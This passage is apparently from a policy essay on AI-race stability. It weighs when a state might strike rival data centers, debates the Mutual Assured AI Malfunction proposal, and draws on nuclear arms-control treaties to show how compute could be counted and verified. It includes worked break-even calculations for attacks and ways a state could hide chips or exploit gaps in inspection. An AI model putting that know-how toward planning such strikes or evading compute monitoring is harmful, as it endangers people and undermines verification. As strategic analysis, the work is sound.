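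A small risk of nuclear war matters more than any of this. If the attacker also sees a 1 percent chance of a nuclear war that would cost it $100 trillion, the expected cost of the strike rises to $1.2 trillion, and the break-even delay to 24 months. Fear of losing the race makes a strike more attractive. A government might believe that defeat would cost it $50 trillion and that each month of delay makes defeat 4 percentage points less likely. Each month would then be worth $2 trillion, so even a one-month delay would justify the strike's expected cost.

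Nobody knows what a month is worth, so a government has to act on its beliefs. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends on what leaders expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. A government might attack because it wrongly believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

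### Why the motive is mostly preventive

Unlike exposed missiles, which give both sides a reason to strike first, exposed data centers mainly give the rival a reason, usually to head off a future threat. The owner doesn't need to strike before it loses a data center campus, because it could still retaliate with its missiles, submarines and hackers.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, describes how a preemptive spiral could start. Each side fears that the other will attack to stop it from reaching superintelligence, so each decides to attack first. This reasoning is weaker for data centers than for missiles, because destroying a rival's data centers doesn't prevent it from destroying yours. It could still apply if leaders expected both sides to lose their data centers and wanted their own to be the last ones running.

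Exposed compute may encourage a race more than it discourages one. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a country able to reach superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack. The leader in a race might therefore hide its progress and skip safety tests to finish sooner, which is the opposite of what a threat of sabotage is supposed to achieve.

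Using AI in war brings back some of the motive to strike first. If a campus serves military commanders, an enemy has reason to hit it as soon as a war starts, so its owner might want to launch operations that depend on its models while they are still running. A government could reduce this pressure by running its most urgent military inference on a small, separate reserve of compute.

An attacker also risks less during a war, because both sides already have less to lose by escalating. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects attacks on American AI infrastructure to seem less outlandish if fighting has already broken out over Taiwan. If war cut the extra expected cost of retaliation from $200 billion to $40 billion, the break-even delay in the example would fall from four months to less than one. A war over Taiwan would probably cut off replacement chips too, so each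 strike would cause a longer delay. The Gulf attacks, which came after the war had begun, fit this pattern.

### The case for leaving compute exposed

Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), want compute to stay vulnerable, as cities were in the Cold War. Their argument starts from superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one country had it, that country might develop weapons that nobody else could resist. If the country lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage a project to build it. They could begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and finally attack the data centers physically.

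*Superintelligence Strategy* mainly aims to deter an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. This might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. If every leading project is vulnerable to sabotage, no country can count on completing a recursion, and all have a reason to accept slower development under agreed limits.

Fortified data centers would upset this balance, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states reach understandings not to build them. They compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers accepted mutual vulnerability because each expected the other to respond to missile defenses by building more warheads.

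The comparison also suggests how such an agreement could fail. The United States left the treaty in 2002, largely because it wanted defenses against missiles from smaller countries such as North Korea. Similarly, a campus left vulnerable to Chinese sabotage would also be vulnerable to Iran and to terrorists. The agreement would also put much more American compute than Chinese compute at risk, because American companies own far more of it.

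Weak protection would also make theft easier. Delaney lists stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity as an option for people who favor MAIM, because rivals could then see what a project is doing and disrupt it without missiles. But hackers who can disrupt a project may also be able to steal its model weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want to keep dangerous AI from spreading.

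#### Keeping campuses away from cities

MAIM also borrows the Cold War idea of city avoidance, under which each side would spare the other's cities in a war as long as the other did the same. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a larger war.

By the strike rule, putting compute at remote sites makes an attack more attractive, because the victim has less reason to retaliate if fewer people die. Remote sites are a good idea if some sabotage is bound to happen, but less clearly so if the fear of escalation would otherwise prevent it. The proposal would change little for training, since most of the biggest campuses are already in the countryside. It would be harder to apply to inference sites that need to be near their users.

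#### Hardening as a signal

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, six months after the original paper. They argue that the temptation to sabotage comes from the race, and that MAIM is meant to make it less dangerous through agreed warnings, inspections and responses that escalate gradually. Even a country determined to race would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow its research.

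They also treat hardening as evidence of intent. If a country fortified its AI project while rejecting calls for openness and ignoring milder sabotage, other countries would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could then consider "sober next steps," which presumably include physical attack.

Burying data centers is strong evidence that a country is seeking dominance only if few other countries would do it. Suppose nine in ten countries seeking dominance would bury their data centers, but only one in ten others would. Burial would then be strong evidence, but it would become weak evidence if six in ten of the others also buried theirs for fear of drones or terrorists. The UAE began considering underground sites after the Iranian attacks, and nobody suspects it of seeking dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja have a better case for suspecting a country that heavily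 fortifies its data centers and also refuses all inspection.

A workable norm would therefore have to allow fences, drone defenses and backup power, and restrict only protection against attacks by another great power, such as deep burial. Governments could detect large excavations fairly easily. Dispersal would be much harder to restrict, because companies also build more sites when they can't get enough electricity at one.

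### The case for protecting compute

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares MAIM with the conditions that made nuclear deterrence stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, early-warning systems can detect it before it arrives, and the victim knows who launched it. Enough weapons survive to make retaliation almost certain. A gradual advance toward superintelligence has no similarly unmistakable moment, and nobody knows how reliably sabotage would stop it.

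Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need all of this, because a saboteur is trying to stop a project, not retaliate, and the threat can work even if nobody can trace the attack. They think the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program is a closer comparison than nuclear deterrence. This is a fair answer about retaliation and attribution, but it does not settle whether sabotage would succeed. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer could rebuild destroyed data centers, move training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground. If a rival doubts that its attack would work, its threat won't be very convincing.

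Wildeford and Delaney also outline a contrary strategy, in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, harden those projects and make its progress hard to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear limits that both sides understand.

#### What a threatened country would gain by stopping

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise another objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They doubt that the threat of sabotage would stop a determined country, because giving up the project is about as bad as losing it to an attack. If sabotage has an 80 percent chance of ending a project, a country that continues still has a 20 percent chance of finishing, while one that stops has none. Continuing is therefore the better choice unless the attack also does other harm.

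Hendrycks and Khoja propose threatening only especially dangerous work, such as a recursion, so a country that complied could keep the rest of its AI program. This is a good answer if rivals can tell a recursion from ordinary research. If they can't, a country may expect sabotage whatever it does and so have little reason to hold back.

The two countries might sabotage each other even if both would be better off if neither did. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. For illustration, suppose each country gets 3 points if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each country gains one point by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and get 1 point instead of 3. Root found that the possibility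 of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Shared dangers, such as AI that escapes control or spreads to terrorists, could make cooperation worthwhile.

#### Two resilience strategies

Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backward. Nuclear peace depended on each side's inability to disarm the other, while MAIM depends on each side's ability to cripple the other's AI. Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

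- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects.
- The United States would watch foreign AI programs closely.
- It would keep investing so that it did not fall far behind.
- It would make its AI infrastructure and society harder to disrupt, partly by hiding, dispersing, defending and duplicating data centers.

The strategy assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many uneven steps, so no single month will decide who dominates. James Fearon, another contributor to the work by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI would struggle to find and destroy every nuclear weapon, because the defender could use decoys, unpredictable movements and isolated computers, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. A country that kept its nuclear deterrent would have less reason to panic about a rival's lead in AI.

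Fearon's argument is stronger than Mazarr's forecast of gradual progress. AI already does a lot of the work of AI research, so progress could accelerate sharply. But a country would still need time to turn better AI into factories, weapons and trained forces. Mazarr's plan also conflicts with itself, because if both countries hide their compute, neither can watch the other's program as closely as the plan requires.

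*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. In nuclear planning, to "ride out" an attack is to absorb it and respond afterward, rather than launch on a warning that might be false. Under the proposed strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

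These measures affect different parts of the strike rule. A resilient industry recovers faster, so an attack on it causes less delay. Better countermeasures make a Chinese lead less threatening, so the United States has less reason to attack China. The second effect is easy to overlook because most discussion of protecting compute is about discouraging the other side. Achieving it would also be hard, because the United States would have to prepare for weapons that nobody has invented yet.

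### How much delay a strike would buy

How much delay a strike buys depends on how soon new chips make up for the destroyed ones. Suppose a country's stock grows at the recent global rate, a factor of 2.6 a year, and a strike destroys a share *s* of it. If new chips keep arriving as planned, the stock *t* years later, as a multiple of the original amount, is

2.6^*t* − *s*

The table shows how long such a strike would delay a project that needs as much compute as the country has now, or as much as it was due to have in a year.

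| Share destroyed | Delay if the project needs today's amount | Delay if it needs next year's amount |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 3.3 months | 1.4 months |
| 50 percent | 5.1 months | 2.2 months |
| 90 percent | 8.1 months | 3.7 months |

These estimates of delay are optimistic for the victim, because they assume it has somewhere to install the new chips. But even an attack that hit dozens of sites and destroyed 90 percent of the stock would delay a goal a year away by less than four months. At $50 billion a month, that delay is worth about $185 billion, and such a large attack would almost certainly bring heavy retaliation. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

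The attacker could prolong the delay by striking again as new sites opened, or by cutting off the supply of chips. Either would turn a limited strike into a long war. Hitting one campus might suffice if the victim had no other site big enough for the crucial project. A delay of a few months could also matter in a close race. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a delay of 3.7 months would have closed more than half the gap.

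The table also shows that a strike causes more than twice as much delay just before a project reaches its goal as it does a year earlier. This is awkward for MAIM because it gives a rival a reason to wait until the last moment, when a mistake about the other side's progress would do the most harm.

### Whether the threat of retaliation is credible

History suggests that countries are very reluctant to bomb the strategic programs of a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, when China had only a small arsenal, but did not.

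The threat of nuclear retaliation is less convincing once a war has begun. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukraine's smuggled drones hit its nuclear-capable bombers. An American president might also hesitate to risk New York over a data center in Indiana. But an attacker could not rely on a restrained response. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Delaney adds that the United States might be unable to tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a nuclear warhead until it landed.

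A victim of sabotage may not know whom to punish, and Mueller warns that hidden attacks undermine deterrence based on punishment. If sabotage carried only a 2 percent chance of the $1 trillion retaliation, its expected cost would be $20 billion, and the attacker would break even with a delay of about 12 days. The threat of retaliation therefore protects a campus much better from missiles than from hackers or saboteurs, who have to be countered mostly with good security and quick repair.

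Delaney has put odds on the whole sequence, with China as the attacker:

- There is a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months.
- If it does, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down.

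Multiplying these odds gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as its supporters predict. They also give about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, and some of those cases could lead to a major war. The odds are one researcher's judgment, but they show that someone can take MAIM seriously and still expect two in five attacks to fail to bring restraint.

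### What a rival can see

A rival can see a big data center campus from space, but not whether its chips are serving customers, running experiments or training the next model. Arnold warns that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, surprised American officials and companies in January 2025 with a strong model that needed relatively little compute.

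Poor information can lead a government to attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a rival is attempting a recursion. An intelligence agency detects 90 percent of real attempts, but also raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there is no attempt. The chance that an alarm is real is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 16 percent

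About five of every six alarms would be false, even though the agency is right 90 percent of the time. A government that attacked after every alarm would mostly hit ordinary research. Rehman and colleagues fear this situation would become a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to check an alarm. They also note that deterrence can work without exact limits. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, yet no country has shut the grid down. But an attack that blacks out a country is obvious when it happens, whereas the move from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them may be gradual and takes place inside a company.

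Spying on the other side's laboratories could reduce the uncertainty, but Arnold points out that the same spies could steal the research. A country might also spread false information to look less advanced than it is. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Mueller and Fearon, thinks the uncertain period before AGI is the main danger and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, also in that collection, argues that speed is itself dangerous because competitors neglect safety and security. Openness would make false alarms less likely, but a race gives each side more reason to be secretive. Inspections might provide some openness without a faster race, if both sides accepted them.

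### The danger during construction

A half-built hardened data center can be a more tempting target than an ordinary data center or a finished hardened one. A rival can wait a year and still attack an ordinary data center, but it may permanently lose that option with a hardened one once construction is complete.

Suppose the rival sees a 20 percent chance that an underground campus will house a bid for dominance, and values the ability to stop that bid at $2 trillion. Letting the builders finish would cost the rival an expected $400 billion. If the expected cost of retaliation is $200 billion, the rival does better to attack the building site. If the chance of a bid is only 5 percent, waiting has an expected cost of $100 billion, and leaving the site alone is the better choice.

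Construction would leave plenty of time for such calculations. Burying a campus could take six to ten years, Hendrycks and colleagues estimate, and the digging would be visible for much of that time. Before the chips are installed, the site would have few people in it, so attacking it then might seem less provocative. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that a single country could enforce part of the norm against hardening by threatening any project to build a large underground data center.

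Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow is the closest real case. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building it inside a mountain. Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister, later warned that Iran's nuclear program was approaching a "zone of immunity" from Israeli attack. Israel seriously considered striking Iran's nuclear sites in those years but did not, and Fordow went into operation. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed it with some of the heaviest conventional bombs ever built. Building inside the mountain had increased the pressure to attack early, and it did not prevent an attack. A nuclear-armed country building protected compute would be safer than Iran was, but for years its rivals would face the same pressure to attack early.

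Other kinds of protection have no such dangerous middle stage. A spare transformer is useful the day it arrives, and a backup copy of the weights is useful within hours. An owner can add ordinary sites one at a time, and each helps as soon as it opens. None of these steps puts the whole AI program beyond a rival's reach, so the rival has no deadline for attacking.

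## Could dispersed or mobile compute still be monitored under an agreement?

Dispersed or mobile compute could mostly still be monitored if inspectors can count chips as they leave the factory and later check a sample of them in the data centers. Satellites can track big campuses but would miss many small sites. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with mobile missiles, and they solved it by exchanging exact numbers while keeping current positions secret. Chips are harder to monitor than missiles, mainly because an agreement would probably have to cover what they are used for as well as how many there are.

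### The conflict between hiding and counting

Measures that hide compute from an attacker can also hide it from an inspector. If a country splits a gigawatt campus into 170 sites of 6 megawatts each, a rival has more sites to attack but also more to count, and it may assume the worst if it can't count the chips.

*Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1981 study, explains that the SALT II treaty banned intercontinental missiles on surface ships because negotiators could not find a formula that would allow the missiles to be counted and still survive an attack. Visible markings would have helped satellites count the ships, but would also have helped an enemy follow them. Keeping the ships in agreed areas would have shown the enemy where to concentrate its forces.

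### Counting missiles hidden among shelters

On land there was more room for compromise. The designers of the MX shelters wanted Soviet satellites to be able to count the missiles on their way in and again later. In an early design, workers would assemble each missile at a separate plant, in view of satellites, and send it to the shelters on a special railroad. This would take several days, giving satellites time to record each arrival. Crews would assemble the dummies inside the shelter area so that nobody could mistake one for an arriving missile.

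For the later count, each shelter had viewing ports in its roof, according to DSIAC. Crews were meant to open the ports of a whole cluster, let satellites confirm that its 23 shelters held only one missile, then close the ports and move the missile again. The satellite pictures would still prove how many missiles there were, but they would be no use for aiming a warhead once the missile had moved. The Department of Defense left the details of verification out of its 1980 public study because they were classified.

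The Office of Technology Assessment worried that a similar Soviet system would make cheating easier. A country with thousands of empty shelters, and the roads and crews to serve them, could stockpile extra missiles elsewhere and install them quickly. Digging new silos takes much longer, and satellites can see it. The office also pointed out that the fewer missiles a treaty allows, the fewer hidden ones it takes to upset the balance. This applies to chips too. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would add 1 percent to a permitted stock of 10 million but double a permitted stock of 100,000.

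### Mobile missiles under SALT II

American negotiators first tried to ban mobile missiles. In 1972 they dropped that demand to complete an interim agreement, but warned the Soviet Union that they would consider deploying such missiles inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

SALT II, signed in 1979, mainly counted launchers, which are easier to see than missiles. The text in *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* limited each side to a total of 2,400 launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles, falling to 2,250 from 1981. The State Department's *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States and the Soviet Union* (1979) would have banned deploying mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, or testing missiles from them, until December 31, 1981, several years before the first MX would be ready. The treaty never took legal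 effect, so the ban didn't either.

The two sides also disagreed about what to count. SALT II prohibited new fixed launchers, and Soviet officials argued that every MX shelter was one. American officials replied that a shelter couldn't launch anything without a separate launcher containing power supplies and other equipment. Parties to an AI agreement could similarly disagree about whether to count a finished data center with no chips in it.

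### The rules in START I

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, allowed mobile missiles and set detailed rules for counting them. The figures below come from the treaty text in the State Department's *START Treaty*.

1. A missile or mobile launcher counted from the moment it first left the factory. Each side could keep inspectors permanently at the plants where the other made mobile missiles. American inspectors worked at the gate of the plant in Votkinsk, Russia, from 1988, at first under an earlier treaty, until START I expired in 2009.
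2. Every missile for a mobile launcher had a unique identifier, so inspectors could tell whether they were seeing the same missile twice.
3. Each side declared its bases. Trucks carrying missiles had to be based in restricted areas of no more than 5 square kilometers, with at most ten launchers in each. The garages there could not have room for more launchers than the country had declared.
4. Each restricted area lay inside a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers, where the trucks could go on routine trips. A move to another base had to finish within 25 days, and the owner had to notify the other side of such moves. No more than 15 percent of the trucks, or five if that was more, could be away from their restricted areas for this purpose at once.
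5. Either side could ask to see trucks in the open. Within 12 hours, the owner had to open the garage roofs and move the trucks outside, or at least halfway out, and leave them there until 18 hours after the request. Each request could cover up to a tenth of the other side's trucks, all at one base. Each side had seven requests a year, which it could also use for trains or bombers.
6. Inspectors could visit declared sites to check the numbers, and certain other sites to look for secret missile assembly.
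7. Each side could have no more than 250 spare missiles for mobile launchers and 110 spare launchers. Storage sites had to be at least 100 kilometers from the deployment areas for the same type of missile, which made it harder to bring the spares into use unnoticed.

The treaty banned the deployments that would have been hardest to monitor. Neither side could put intercontinental missiles on surface ships or the seabed, or nuclear weapons in orbit.

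### Knowing the number but not the positions

START I prohibited concealment that interfered with verification, but made an exception for cover and concealment at missile bases and in deployment areas. An owner could therefore hide a truck in a forest as long as the total was right. After an exercise in which the trucks scattered, inspectors could visit a base and check that

launchers at the base + launchers still away ≤ number declared for the base

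They didn't need to know where the missing trucks were.

This arrangement left the trucks vulnerable at home, and as Hobson warned, they were safe only if they left in time. In the earlier example, one warhead could wreck ordinary trucks across about 79 square kilometers, far more than a restricted area. Covering a full deployment area of 125,000 square kilometers would take about 1,600 warheads, about a third of the 4,900 that START I let each side keep on its ballistic missiles.

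In a crisis, either side could put hiding its missiles ahead of letting the other side count them. It could declare an "operational dispersal" of any length, involving any number of missiles, and then stop sending most notices and refuse inspections and displays. It had to resume the notices within three days of the end of the dispersal, and the other side regained the right to inspect after four days. The other side could also make two extra requests for displays in the following month.

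### The end of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to NTI's *United States Missile Overview*. The treaty ended the permanent monitoring at the factory gate but extended unique identifiers to every missile and heavy bomber it covered. It also required notice before new mobile missiles left the factory and allowed 18 inspections a year.

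*The Air Force's new ICBM is nearly ready to fly* reports that the treaty's limits bound the United States until February 5, 2026. Most of the checking had stopped long before then. Inspections paused in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing most data. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries used in 2021, so keeping its rules in force would have required a new agreement. A successor that restored only the warhead limits would leave out the inspections and notices, which are the most useful parts as a model for compute.

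### Applying the rules to chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments could check compliance with an AI agreement, assuming that a state is willing to spend billions of dollars to cheat. It recommends tracking chips from the factory onward instead of relying on a search for secret data centers. The table matches each START I rule with a possible equivalent for compute.

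| START I rule | Possible rule for compute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at the factory gate | Count AI chips as they leave the plants | Misses chips made earlier |
| Unique identifiers | A serial number and registry entry for every chip | Owners have to report sales and breakdowns |
| Declared bases | Declared data centers | Gives an attacker a list of targets |
| Notices of movement | An update whenever chips move | Companies move chips often |
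| Displays in the open | Visits to count a random sample, or electronic location checks | Visits are intrusive, and secure location checks aren't ready |
| Satellites | Satellites and electricity records | Small sites don't stand out |
| Limits on spares | Seals and cameras on stored chips | Owners need quick access after an attack |

Monitoring at the factory gate may work even better for chips than it did for missiles. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors would have to follow the chips through packaging and server assembly, but both steps also involve few companies.

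Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem, because nobody has kept a central record of them. If AI compute keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, though, the chips that exist when monitoring starts will make up only 38 percent of computing power after one year and 15 percent after two. They could still be enough for a secret project, so governments would need to find as many as possible through company sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers.

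A registry would list who owns each chip and where it is. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set one up in less than a year. Inspectors could check the registry by looking at a random sample of chips. If 1 percent of a country's registered chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). Some missing chips would have innocent explanations, such as an unreported breakdown, so inspectors would also need to know how many chips normally go missing.

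#### Checking location from a distance

A chip could also help prove its location. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive. No signal can travel more than 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometers of the server. Measurements from several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

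A check like this suits an owner who fears attack, because it can be deliberately imprecise. A circle with a radius of 600 kilometers covers about 1.1 million square kilometers, nine times the largest deployment area in START I. A rival could confirm that a chip was still in the right part of the country without learning which building to attack.

The method works only if nobody can copy the secret key. Some chips, including the H100, already have one, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is secure against the most capable governments. They estimate that better-protected chips are at least two years away. An alternative is to enclose existing chips in a tamper-proof box with a separate security processor. The box might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install, and installation would require physical access to each chip. Until then, monitoring could rely on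 inspections and cameras.

An owner could also keep most addresses secret by giving a rival an encrypted list of its sites and revealing only the entries that the rival picked at random for inspection. If the rival chose 5 percent of the sites each year, the other 95 percent would stay secret that year. The owner couldn't change the list after handing it over to cover up a false entry.

### Large campuses and small sites

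Large fixed campuses are the easiest to monitor. Satellites can already find them, so their owners give up little by declaring them. Inspectors can then count the chips inside and monitor the exits with cameras.

Small sites are much harder to find. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes use. About 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and most data center power goes to work other than AI, so electricity records and satellite images would produce many false leads. Searching for undeclared sites might work if only clusters of more than 50,000 chips mattered, but several smaller clusters can now train a model together.

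Dispersal also increases the number of inspections needed. If the owner of a gigawatt campus split it among 170 sites, inspecting every site twice a year would take 340 visits instead of two. With the 18 inspections a year that New START allowed, inspectors would reach about a tenth of the sites. If the owner were cheating at ten sites, inspectors would have roughly a 70 percent chance of visiting at least one of them that year. That might be enough to deter a cautious government, but not one that needed only a few months to finish its project.

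For these reasons Scher and Thiergart would like countries to put their AI chips in fewer places, whereas a planner worried about missiles would spread them out. They also advise against putting AI data centers on sensitive military sites, because governments would be reluctant to admit inspectors there. This advice conflicts with the plans of a government that wants a protected reserve of compute for its armed forces. A separate site a few kilometers from the base might be a reasonable compromise.

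### Containers, the seabed and orbit

Containers are the closest match to missile trucks. The mobile reserve described earlier had 375 containers with 576 GPUs each. An agreement could give every container an identifier, assign it to a declared depot and let the other side ask to see it. At ten to a depot, as in START I, the reserve would need 38 depots. The containers could scatter in a crisis, and inspectors would count them when they came back. A rival would probably insist on such rules, because the reserve's 216,000 GPUs could train a large model if the owner brought them together and linked them with fast cables.

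Underwater data centers are easier to detect while companies are building them than when they are running. Teague and colleagues examined several ways to find a seabed cluster of 100,000 H100 equivalents:

- Heat from the cluster would usually disperse before it reached the surface. Satellites would be likely to notice it only in shallow, calm water.
- Electrical equipment would make a steady hum, which a floating sensor might pick up from 5 to 20 kilometers away. That would usually put the sensor inside the owner's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms make similar sounds.
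- Underwater drones with sonar could map the site and confirm what it was, but they would probably need the owner's permission.
- Satellites can't see the capsules themselves, but they can watch the shipyards that make them and the ships that install them. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables such a cluster would need.

The last method is the most likely to succeed, unless the owner finished the work before monitoring began. Even then, repair ships would have to return often to the same spot. Teague and colleagues conclude that a seabed cluster is an unlikely way to break an agreement, and that underground sites or ordinary industrial buildings are a greater concern. An agreement could make the seabed even less attractive by allowing shared networks of underwater microphones, and a country that refused them would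 draw suspicion.

Satellites in orbit are easy to track and count, and outsiders can estimate their power from the size of their solar panels. Nobody can inspect the chips in orbit, so inspectors would have to count them before launch. That count should stay reliable for longer than one on the ground because, without repair crews, a satellite can lose working chips but not gain any. It would still be difficult to tell what the chips were doing.

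### How chips differ from missiles

The most obvious difference between AI chips and the weapons limited by START I is their number. The treaty allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, while Epoch AI estimates that there are 16 million H100 equivalents worldwide, or 10,000 times as many. Inspectors can manage this by checking a sample. Ownership is a harder problem, because most chips belong to companies, which have trade secrets and customers' data to protect and can sell their old hardware to anyone.

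Companies and governments can also use chips located in other countries. START I banned both sides from basing their strategic weapons abroad, but Chinese companies already rent large amounts of compute overseas, and American companies build data centers in the Gulf. A registry would therefore need to record who uses the chips, as well as who owns them and where they are.

Even the definition of an AI chip is uncertain, because the line between one and a powerful gaming processor depends on current technology. Intercontinental missiles did not pose this problem, since everyone could agree on what they were.

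#### What the chips are doing

A missile has one use, so counting it tells a rival most of what it needs to know. The same chips can answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart discuss several ways to tell the difference:

- The operator could keep a log of every job, and inspectors could run some of the jobs again on computers that both sides trust. Such computers don't exist yet.
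- Inspectors could try to recognize training from its power use, though a determined state could probably make this unreliable.
- Engineers could limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 might have fast links inside but only a slow one to the outside, which is enough to send text to users but too slow for ordinary large-scale training.

Limiting network links to slow speeds seems the most promising option for dispersed inference sites, because inspectors could check the links without reading anyone's data or code. Training methods that need less communication would weaken this check, so the permitted speed might have to fall over time.

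Logs have to be very complete to be useful. A site with 100,000 chips produces 876 million chip-hours of work a year. If inspectors could account for 95 percent of that, 44 million chip-hours would be unaccounted for, about twice the roughly 21 million Meta used in the 54-day stretch of Llama 3 training mentioned earlier. To rule out a hidden run the size of Meta's, inspectors would have to account for nearly 98 percent.

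The amount of compute that matters also keeps falling, so an agreement could not use the same numbers for 15 years, as START I could. By one estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a rule written for sites with 5,000 chips would have to apply to sites with about 185 after three years to cover equally capable models.

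#### Gaps in monitoring

The crisis exemption in START I would be more dangerous for compute than it was for missiles. If inspectors lost sight of 100 missile trucks for a month and then counted 100 again, little would have changed. But in 30 days, 100,000 H100s could do 72 million chip-hours of work, more than three times as much as Meta's chips did in its 54-day stretch. Inspectors would then find the same number of chips, but the owner could have trained a new model and stored it on a hard drive.

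An agreement could reduce this risk by letting only some of the compute go unmonitored in a crisis. The containers for urgent military work could scatter, while cameras stayed on at the big campuses, whose locations are already known. Containers that are moving around can't easily train a large model together, so a gap in monitoring them would matter less.

#### Spare chips for rebuilding

A rival could reasonably suspect that chips stored to replace a destroyed campus were meant for a sudden expansion, especially if a finished building stood empty nearby. Spare missiles might raise a similar suspicion, and START I addressed it by limiting their number and requiring them to be kept at a distance.

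In peacetime, stored chips are the easiest kind to monitor because they should be idle. Inspectors could record serial numbers, seal the racks and put cameras on the doors, which would make any large withdrawal obvious. After an attack, the owner would have to break the seals immediately, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on how soon inspectors could return and where the chips could go.
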